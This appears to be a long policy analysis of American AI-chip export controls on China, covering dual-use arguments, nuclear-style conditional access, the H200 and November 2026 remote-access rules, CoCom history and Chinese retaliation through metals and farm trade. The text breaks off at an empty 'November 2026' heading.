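The argument from uncertainty is probably the best version of the dual-use case, because it relies less on guesses about what Chinese leaders want and more on observable facts about how China's economy works. But it still needs a premise about the two countries' relations, because uncertainty is alarming only when one of the possibilities is dangerous. Kot points out that the United States worries less about Taiwan's longstanding dominance in advanced chipmaking than about China's rise.

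Kot also considers the objection that fear came first, and that officials who already see China as a threat will suspect every Chinese company of military ties. The embargo after the Korean War is a good example, since Washington did not try to separate civilian trade from military trade. A proper test would compare two periods in which the United States feared China equally but could distinguish civilian from military use better in one than in the other. Kot doubts that two such periods exist, and suggests that the fear and the difficulty of telling uses apart reinforce each other.

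A single case can't settle that question, and Kot's thesis doesn't cover how Chinese officials see the United States. But each explanation can account for part of the policy. Civil-military fusion helps to explain why Washington restricted all of China instead of a list of companies, while rivalry explains why it was concerned about what those companies might do.

### The enriched uranium comparison

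Huang dismissed Patel's comparison of compute to enriched uranium, but Belfield (2024) takes it seriously in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Uranium enrichment and AI training both need an input that is hard to produce and take place in large facilities that are difficult to hide. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, controls dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

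Nuclear trade rules depend less on friendship than the chip rules do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments may supply nuclear material and the equipment for processing it to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Japan and Germany, both close American allies, accept its inspectors too. A country that meets the conditions can buy reactors and fuel even if the seller doesn't much like its government.

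Politics still affects nuclear export controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and gives them different obligations from other members. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty, after the United States lobbied for one. But the United States has also treated China as a customer for at least some of the world's most dangerous technology, allowing the sale of reactors under an agreement that limits them to peaceful purposes.

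Those conditions are easier to check for uranium than for chips. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, most reactor fuel has 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon typically uses about 90 percent. An inspector can weigh the stock, test a sample and compare the results with the operator's records. No similar test can show what a chip was used for. A meter could count the calculations in a training run, but the total would show the run's size, not its purpose. The finished model is also a file, so unlike uranium, it can be copied.

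Chips do give a supplier one advantage in enforcing conditions. Belfield argues that they are hard to stockpile, because each generation is soon outdated and a developer at the frontier has to keep buying. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, remains usable for decades. A country that broke its promises about chips and was cut off would fall further behind each year, although its existing chips would still be good enough for many military tasks.

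Nuclear suppliers can also give a country the civilian benefit without the most dangerous equipment, by selling it reactor fuel but not enrichment machines. The nearest equivalent for AI would be renting out chips under supervision, which the remote access rule of November 2026 restricted. If the aim were only to control how buyers use the chips, renting would be an obvious compromise.

### Chips in return for inspection

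Belfield proposes a system of conditional access modelled on the one for nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards, monitor countries' compliance, and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating governments would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. A compliant country would require developers to report their largest training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect their models from theft, and accept independent tests.

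The supplying countries would start with a register of advanced chips, based on reports from as few as six companies. They would then add random audits to catch smuggling and build security features into new chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system only after these steps. A country that failed to qualify could correct the problem and apply again. Belfield accepts that China might see the arrangement as antagonistic, but thinks it would be less antagonistic than the controls in force in 2024, because it would offer "a path for loosening this restriction".

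China might not be able to join the agency. Belfield thinks it would more likely consist of American allies without China, because the two powers are generally antagonistic, China objects to the chip controls, and the US fears spying. If China can't expect to join, the offer of chips to members means little to it.

The conditions don't address the military worry very well either. The IAEA's founding statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield's agency would instead try to prevent AI development that was "unsafe or insecure". A Chinese laboratory could report its training run, pass every safety test and then give the model to the army. Conditional access might reduce the danger of accidents and stolen models, but it would do little to reassure American officers planning for a war over Taiwan.

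The technology for checking compliance is also unfinished. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 proposed mechanisms. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used how many chips, and power meters can reveal a large data centre. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be more useful for a treaty, but they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to become common enough. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated in a few countries for much longer than that.

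Ansari recommends holding meters to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which a government may be able to tamper with the equipment but can't do so without leaving evidence. Such meters could support an agreement on how much computing each side uses for its largest training runs. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators didn't need to agree about each other's intentions to limit missile launchers, because each side could count the other's by satellite. A similar limit on compute would address the security dilemma more directly than a promise of civilian use, and it would have to bind the United States as well.

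Offering China such a path would be good evidence that Washington wanted to reduce a danger and not just to keep China down. But it wouldn't settle whether the controls were hostile, because governments often attach conditions to sanctions on countries they treat as enemies. In 2015 Iran accepted nuclear limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief, and few people saw the deal as a sign of friendship. A restriction can also be permanent without being hostile. For example, the United States wouldn't sell Britain, an ally, a nuclear warhead for civilian research on any terms.

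The argument depends more on what the United States asks for in return for chips than on China's intentions. It could ask for access to data centres, which is related to the danger the chips create and which China could grant without changing its system of government. Demanding that the Communist Party give up power would make the offer meaningless. China also has to believe that the United States will keep its word. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to keep building their own chips whatever Washington offers.

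The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 offers a limited form of conditional access, but it relies on certificates about the buyer rather than a treaty with inspectors. To go further, the US would need China's cooperation, because Chinese companies may not accept a foreign government's export inspection without their Commerce Ministry's consent. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* called a planned dialogue between the two governments on AI governance an "off-ramp" from their conflict. The US could use those talks to ask for that consent and to find out what China would want to inspect in return.

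## Can a stable line be drawn around frontier chips?

Sullivan promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies, but the American government has enlarged it almost every year since. Critics conclude that the controls can't stay limited to chips for long. In their view, buyers find a way around each rule, officials extend the rule to stop them, and eventually the United States is restricting most of its trade with China, even if no one set out to treat China as an enemy.

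This slippery-slope argument mixes two separate claims. The first is that whatever justifies controlling chips would justify controlling memory, electricity or steel just as well. The second is that officials who start with chips won't stop there. The second could be true even if the first is false, because a government can have a good reason to stop and still not do so.

Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued something close to the claim about behaviour in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (CNAS, 2024). He thought the Biden administration's two goals, transforming technology competition and not upending the world economy, were "inherently in conflict". He expected Trump's officials to use at full force the tools that Biden's had been reluctant to use broadly.

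### Performance, user or use

An export rule can restrict chips by their speed, their buyer or their use. American rules do all three, largely because each kind of limit misses some of the chips it is meant to stop.

A performance limit is the easiest to apply, since an exporter can check a chip's data sheet, but chipmakers design products to fit just under it. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, then again with the H20 after officials closed that gap. According to Triolo's Asia Society essay, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, officials then realised that the H20 was ideal for running models, an increasingly important use of chips, and in April 2025 they sent Nvidia, AMD and Intel letters requiring licences for chips they had previously allowed.

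A limit on computing performance can also catch products that nobody was worried about. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300. That is above the limit in the October 2023 rule, so Nvidia needed a licence to send the card to China. It brought out a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

Naming the buyers avoids that mistake, but until September 2025 the Entity List covered only the companies named on it. A listed firm's subsidiaries could keep buying, even those it owned outright. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, according to its *News and Updates*. Six weeks later BIS suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

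The chip rules also cover any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. That coverage became doubtful after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule, which had rewritten parts of the older rules. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. An Nvidia official said this changed nothing for the company, because a letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get a licence, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

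Export controls that target a buyer also restrict harmless goods. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending sensors and car software to Huawei without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the sensors have a broad range of consumer uses, including in smartphones and cars. The sales broke the rules because the buyer was Huawei, and the bureau could regulate a German company's foreign-made goods only through the foreign direct product rule.

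The dual-use argument is about how chips are used, so a rule that forbade only military use would fit it best. But sellers can't see what a chip is used for after they sell it. Officials therefore rely on rough signs of its use, such as the chip's data sheet or the location of a company's headquarters.

Some of the growth in the rules involves no change of purpose. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from getting chips as powerful as the H100, then extending the rule to the H800 and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad just makes the original rule work. A critic who counts these repairs as steps down a slippery slope is counting the same restriction several times.

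### Back along the supply chain

The controls have also spread to things that aren't chips. *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) is an interview with Wolf, a former BIS official, published days after the first chip rule. Wolf, whose law firm represented many of the affected companies, said export controls after the Cold War had focused on items with an identifiable link to weapons. An official could ask whether a component resisted radiation or worked at a frequency used by military radar.

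Wolf explained that the 2022 rule restricted items "several layers" back from the weapon. Modernising an army takes advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which are made with special machines and software, which need engineers to support them. The rule restricted all of these, although Wolf had no doubt that the overwhelming majority of their uses were commercial. But he said it was "not a broad decoupling agenda", because its drafters had tried not to restrict the older kinds of chip used in everyday products.

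This reasoning could continue indefinitely, since the machines need lenses and the lenses need glass. How far officials follow it depends on their goal. In a September 2022 speech that Schneider read out to Wolf, Sullivan said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. That goal gives a government reason to restrict anything that might narrow its lead, whereas one that only wants to deny a large military advantage can stop much sooner. The wider goal probably explains more of the growth in controls than leaks do.

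The 2022 rule restricted supplies to Chinese factories making logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. Triolo points out that leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres, so nobody in the industry called 16/14 "advanced". The rule also covered factories making fairly ordinary kinds of memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. In August 2025 it ended an exemption that had let a few foreign companies supply their own Chinese factories without licences. BIS said it would grant these companies licences to keep the factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

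The controls also drew in other countries. Triolo lists Taiwan, through the rule on goods made with American technology, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, through restrictions on uses and on American staff. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to the weights of some closed AI models, which aren't physical goods.

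Triolo thinks the small yard became "quite wide" and that officials can't show how much security each extension added. He works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, but a lobbyist for tighter controls would describe much the same sequence. He overstates the yard's width, though, by including wind turbines, electric vehicles, batteries and medicines because Sullivan and other officials called them important to national security. Washington has used tariffs and subsidies for most of those goods and has not put them under anything like the chip controls.

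So far the lasting extensions of the controls have mostly stayed close to computing. The clearest exception came in mid-2025, when the United States held up shipments of ethane and jet-engine parts to China for several weeks to bargain in a trade dispute. Because it then lifted those restrictions, they aren't evidence that chip controls lead to controls on ethane, but they do show that officials with licensing powers may use those powers for something other than keeping technology from an army.

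### The H200 rule of January 2026

Gertz's prediction fits 2025 fairly well, at least until the retreat on subsidiaries. But in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the policy's central control by opening case-by-case review to H200-class chips, which fits the prediction badly.

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and data moves between the chip and its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory limit corrects the weakness the H20 exposed. According to AMD's published figures, its MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so officials seem to have fitted the limits to a product already on the market.

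The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports can't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must check the performance of each shipment, which it can do by testing a sample.
- The sale must comply with the bans on military users and uses, and the buyer must screen its customers to stop unauthorised remote access.
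- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Together with the 50 percent cap, this makes it hard to repeat the H800 workaround. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

Much of this has little to do with how the Chinese army might use a chip. The conditions on American orders and factory capacity protect American customers. BIS also said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That aim is closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned than to the largest possible lead. Triolo favours going further in that direction, with a performance limit that rises as technology advances, regular updates and a standing group of technical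 advisers. Such a line would keep moving, but companies could predict how. It would also let China buy better chips every year, which is acceptable only if the concern is how far behind China is, rather than what its army can do in absolute terms.

The US government also takes a share of H200 revenue, which Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* puts at 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can charge an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time.

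This payment is awkward for anyone who defends the controls on security grounds. Paying the US Treasury doesn't make an H200 less useful to the Chinese army, and if the chip is safe enough to sell, security is no reason to charge for it.

Oddly, the rule also gives a Chinese company case-by-case review if it wants H200s in Shanghai but keeps the presumption of denial if it wants them in Germany, where American officials could inspect them more easily. This makes more sense if the aim is to route every sale through the American laboratory and subject it to the tariff and volume cap. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, and Triolo reports that it had approved no exports by late February.

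### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The American government had left the gap for rented computing open. BIS advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Singapore's Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

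The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The requirement applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies if a data centre first serves other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

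Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but operators that hope to buy the next generation have a strong reason to comply. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

The separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies even to data centres with no Chinese customers. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made by outside manufacturers such as TSMC, so the rule restricts China's own designs as well as American products.

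The 12-million limit is easier to picture as a number of chips:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,990 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 |
| A chip at the January rule's ceiling | 21,000 | 571 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |

A large AI data centre has tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a threshold of 758 is low. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that it is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

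A Chinese company could rent enough computing to train DeepSeek's V3 without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule. V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 chips would supply in about five months. But V3 dates from 2024, and a frontier model now takes far more computing.

The limit also applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" data centres that share work. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would seem to stay under the limit at each one while using 7,000 chips in total. It would struggle to train one large model across ten separate sites, but could easily run copies of a finished model. In this example of the behavioural slope, BIS might respond to the workaround by counting a customer's total use across all data centres, which would require operators to tell each other or the government who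 their customers are.

The same government had used a very different figure less than two years earlier. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s. Officials made the exception because they thought that amount posed no significant security risk. It didn't cover Chinese-owned companies, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but a limit that more than halves depending on the customer doesn't measure how much computing is dangerous.

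Disagreements inside the administration also affected the timing. BIS officials said in their news release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its publication. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, the Treasury Secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not. President Trump said that one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. If he is right about his officials, where they draw the line depends partly on how friendly they want to be with China.

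### Shops and social networks that build AI

An exemption in the November rule tests whether a line can be drawn by how chips are used. AsiaOne reports that the licence requirement won't apply to systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department said don't pose the same national security threat. Morrison Foerster calls this the "commercial recommender exception". A recommender is the software that chooses which products or videos to show each person.

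Alibaba runs some of China's largest online shops and develops the Qwen family of AI models. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and develops the Doubao models. The drafters probably did not intend the exemption to cover everything that an online retailer or a social media company does, because that would free two of China's leading AI developers from a rule meant to limit Chinese AI development.

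The exemption makes more sense if it covers only recommendation. A system that suggests shoes has little military use, so the government has a fair reason to leave it alone. But enforcing the exemption would require someone to know what the chips are doing. ByteDance could use a cluster to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and many recommenders are large neural networks that run on the same processors. A data centre operator could separate the two kinds of work and keep records, but it would have to trust its customer's description or inspect the customer's software.

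American officials disagree about how to classify Alibaba and Tencent. Triolo notes that the Defense Department has associated both companies with China's military, although it withdrew an updated list of such companies in February 2026 after pressure from the White House. One department may therefore see a company as a military concern while another sees some of its computers as serving ordinary commerce, and both could be right.

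Lenders haven't treated the exemption as a safe harbour. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that banks and funds slowed or paused financing for data centres serving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent within days. Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The bankers may have wanted time to read the rule. But if nobody can tell which computers are exempt, cautious companies will behave as if none are, and the restriction will reach further than its drafters said it should.

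### Memory chips, electricity and matters of degree

Huang told Patel that the reasoning behind chip controls would apply equally to memory chips and electricity. AI does need both, but that isn't enough to justify withholding them. A product must also meet the tests of military gain, scarcity and substitutes.

Export controls can't limit China's electricity supply, because the United States sells China none and China generates more than twice as much as the United States does. Ordinary memory is also a poor candidate for controls, because it goes into every phone and laptop and Chinese companies make it themselves.

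Only three companies, two South Korean and one American, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and frontier chips can't work well without it. By these tests it belongs on the list almost as clearly as the chips do, and officials put it there more than a year before Huang spoke. Chipmaking machines are a harder case. Few companies can make the best ones, but the same machine may print chips for cars, washing machines and missiles, so refusing to sell it denies China many harmless products along with the dangerous ones.

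Huang could reply that these are all differences of degree, and that a government can always find a little more military value or scarcity when it wants to. That is true, but other laws draw lines where the differences are also of degree. A driver just over the legal alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, yet the law doesn't have to choose between allowing drunk driving and banning anyone who has consumed any alcohol from driving. The limit works because very drunk drivers are much more dangerous than sober ones and because the police can measure alcohol levels.

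Chip controls have the first of these advantages and only part of the second. An H200 is plainly closer to the danger than a soybean, but TPP measures speed, not military value, and chips keep getting faster. The argument from degree therefore shows that the United States can reasonably restrict frontier chips without restricting electricity, but not that the right TPP limit is 4,800 or 21,000, or that whoever sets the limit will leave it there.

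### CoCom's lists

Western governments maintained a comparable line against the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) started work in 1950 with the United States and its main European allies, and Japan joined soon afterwards. It met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Its members kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods that they agreed not to sell to communist countries, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

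CoCom lengthened its lists during the Korean War and restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. After the war the European members wanted to trade, and CoCom cut the lists heavily in 1954 and again in 1958. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1957, and most other members followed. The United States pushed for tighter controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1987 members promised stricter enforcement after it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Members cut the lists again as the Cold War ended, and they closed CoCom in 1994.

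American export controls on computers continued to narrow after that. By 2002, Chinese civilian buyers could get computers capable of up to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, about 27 times the 1996 limit. Officials raised the limit because ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding it, and they recognised that any fixed limit would cover more everyday products as technology improved.

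This history is evidence against the strongest version of the slippery slope argument. In four decades, CoCom's lists never became a ban on all trade, even though its members plainly regarded the Soviet Union as an adversary. Western companies sold the Soviets grain, machinery and equipment for gas pipelines throughout much of the period. But the history also gives little reason to expect a stable line. The lists grew when governments were frightened and shrank when relations improved or exporters became impatient, so their length depended on politics at least as much as on technology.

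CoCom also required its members to decide unanimously, so the United States couldn't add an item to the common lists over British or French objections. When President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, their governments told them to honour their contracts, and he lifted the sanctions within months. Today's chip controls have no unanimity requirement, though they have some foreign support. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and Malaysia requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). But Malaysia had no vote on the November rule that put it on a list of risky destinations.

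The Soviet Union also traded much less with the West than China does, and few Western companies depended on it, so CoCom was cheaper to maintain than the chip controls are. American exporters now have more reason to resist each extension, as Nvidia has done, and China has far more ability to impose economic costs in response.

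## Do chip controls damage the rest of the trading relationship?

Even if American officials permanently limited the controls to frontier chips, the Chinese government could respond by restricting other goods. It has done so several times since 2023, mostly by limiting exports of metals that American factories need. This is another version of the slippery-slope argument, in which ordinary trade suffers even if the United States never expands its controls.

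It is hard to tell whether chip controls damage the rest of the trading relationship, because the United States and China have also been fighting over tariffs and have negotiated chip rules in the same meetings as tariffs, metals and soybeans.

### Why China answers with metals and soybeans

China sells the United States no frontier chips, so it can't respond to a chip ban by withholding them. A tariff on American chips would mostly hurt Chinese companies that want more of them. Chinese officials therefore look for goods that the United States needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Sullivan described much the same tests of scarcity and substitutes.

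Metals meet those tests well. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and some chips, and about 60 percent of its refined germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cable and night-vision lenses. It also refines about 90 percent of rare earths, a group of 17 metals best known for their use in strong magnets for electric motors and missiles. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries in 2024, but a shortage of a few magnets can stop a car factory.

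China is also a big buyer of American soybeans. It can buy them from other countries, but American farmers have no other customer of that size, and those farmers vote in states that presidents care about.

Retaliation also hurts China, though, because it loses sales and pushes customers to look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. China therefore has a reason to reopen supplies before its customers can do without them. Huang makes the same complaint about American chip controls, which he says push Chinese customers toward Huawei.

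### What came before each Chinese measure

| Announced | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | Three days earlier, the Netherlands published limits on exports of chipmaking machines |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for graphite exports | Three days earlier, the United States tightened its chip rules |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | The day before, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 organisations |
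| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | A 10 percent American tariff took effect the same day |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them | Two days earlier, President Trump announced a further 34 percent tariff |
| 9 October 2025 | Much wider controls on rare earths, including goods made abroad | Ten days earlier, the United States extended its Entity List to subsidiaries |
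| 5 August 2026 | Tighter controls on drone parts, among other measures | American regulators had restricted Chinese telecoms, drones and other equipment |

Timing alone is weak evidence that a Chinese measure responds to chip controls, because the two governments act against each other so often that almost any measure closely follows another. It helps to know what Chinese officials said at the time and whether they aimed the measure at the United States in particular.

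China's 2023 export controls on gallium and germanium applied to every country, and the government justified them on national security grounds. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice commerce minister, said they were only a start, and that China would go further if the restrictions on its technology industries continued. The chip controls, including those imposed by American allies, almost certainly prompted these measures. Chinese customs recorded no exports of the two metals in August 2023, while companies waited for licences. Shipments later resumed, but the European price of germanium had roughly doubled by late 2024.

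China's December 2024 export ban is the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls, since it came within a day of them and named the United States. Its effect on prices is harder to isolate. The European price of antimony, which hardens bullets and makes plastics less flammable, more than tripled during 2024, but most of the rise came before the ban. China had begun requiring licences for antimony exports in September, and mines were already producing too little.

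A month before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete loss of Chinese gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. That is about 0.01 percent of its annual output, although a few manufacturers would bear most of the loss. China also evidently has as much trouble enforcing its ban as the United States has enforcing its chip controls. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, far more than usual, and Chinese officials accused foreign buyers of helping smugglers.

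Through 2024, chip controls provoked retaliation, but most of it stayed close to technology. China restricted raw materials and investigated American chip companies such as Micron and Nvidia. It didn't respond to the chip rules by putting new tariffs on American soybeans or by stopping toy sales.

### Tariffs and magnets in 2025

Farm goods came into the dispute through tariffs. In early 2025 President Trump twice raised tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, saying that China hadn't stopped the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. After the second increase, in March, China put tariffs of 10 or 15 percent on American chicken, wheat, cotton, soybeans and other farm products.

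The rare-earth controls followed in April, and their timing suggests they were a response to tariffs. China announced the licence requirements on the same day as a 34 percent tariff that matched Trump's. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) instead presents the controls as a reply to American limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. The American restriction on Nvidia's H20 can't have been the cause, because it came several days later.

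These controls did more damage than any of the earlier ones. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets, and the European price of dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, roughly tripled within a month. Meanwhile, the two governments had raised tariffs to 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones, high enough to make much of the trade pointless.

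A disagreement about chips helped prolong the dispute that tariffs had started. Negotiators meeting in Geneva in May cut those tariffs sharply for 90 days. The US Commerce Department then warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules, and Beijing said this undermined the new agreement. China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, and Washington held up shipments of ethane and jet-engine parts. Another round of talks, in London in June, got supplies moving again.

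China's October 2025 controls are the hardest to classify. They would have required a licence for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value, copying the American foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Ministry blamed the extension of the US Entity List to subsidiaries, along with new American port fees on Chinese ships. So an export control was one of the triggers, but the Entity List covers many companies that have nothing to do with AI chips. Chinese officials also couldn't easily have drafted such an elaborate system in the ten days after the extension, so they may well have had it ready and been waiting for an occasion.

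Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff the next day. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce.

### What the truce exchanged

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend its October rare-earth controls, issue general licences for the metals it had restricted since 2023, drop its farm tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies. In return, the United States would cut tariffs by 10 percentage points, delay its port fees and suspend for a year its export-control rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

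China also promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. It had bought about 27 million tonnes in 2024, so the promise mostly restored trade that the tariff war had interrupted.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China also agreed to buy at least $17 billion of other American farm goods a year through 2028 (Roy, 2026, *U.S. says China to buy $17 billion of agricultural goods annually*; ARY News, *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually*). The two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", with tariff cuts of "equivalent scale" on each side, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

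In September each government put forward about $30 billion of goods for those cuts, according to ABC News' *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). The products range from American corn and cosmetics to Chinese household appliances and toys (AsiaOne's *China, US agree tariff cuts on $76b of goods* (2026), a Reuters story). Thirty billion dollars is about 28 percent of what the United States sold to China in 2025 and 10 percent of what it bought from China.

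The Board of Trade is evidence that restrictions on chips don't have to spread to all other trade. The United States and China impose export controls on each other, but they set up the board for goods they would rather keep out of the dispute. They still have to agree on which goods those are, and either government could later decide that a product has become sensitive.

China has also kept its promises unevenly. On 6 November 2026, American officials told Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing must immediately deliver the rare earths and farm purchases it had promised (*US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Two weeks later, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026) reported that China was on track with soybeans but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Its rare-earth shipments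 were still far below pre-trade-war levels, although the White House had described the new licences as the "de facto removal" of China's controls. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". If it delivered everything at once, it would have little left to withhold when the next American restriction came.

### Drones and printers, August 2026

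On 5 August 2026 China announced several measures against the United States. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), the government ordered case-by-case reviews of drones, key drone components and related technology exported to the United States. It also banned six American organisations from dealings with anyone in China, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and stopped American certification agencies from doing follow-up factory inspections for Chinese certifiers.

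The Commerce Ministry gave reasons unrelated to AI chips. It blamed the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, for a series of restrictions on Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables. It also mentioned recent American import curbs on robotics equipment and power inverters, and said it had singled out the six organisations for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs.

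The ministry called its response "overall restrained". The drone controls could still hurt American drone makers, many of which depend on Chinese motors and batteries. But China was retaliating against limits on what it may sell to Americans, and would have done so even if the United States had never restricted chip exports. Those limits come under the separate security test that Sullivan applied to Huawei equipment and connected cars.

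### November 2026

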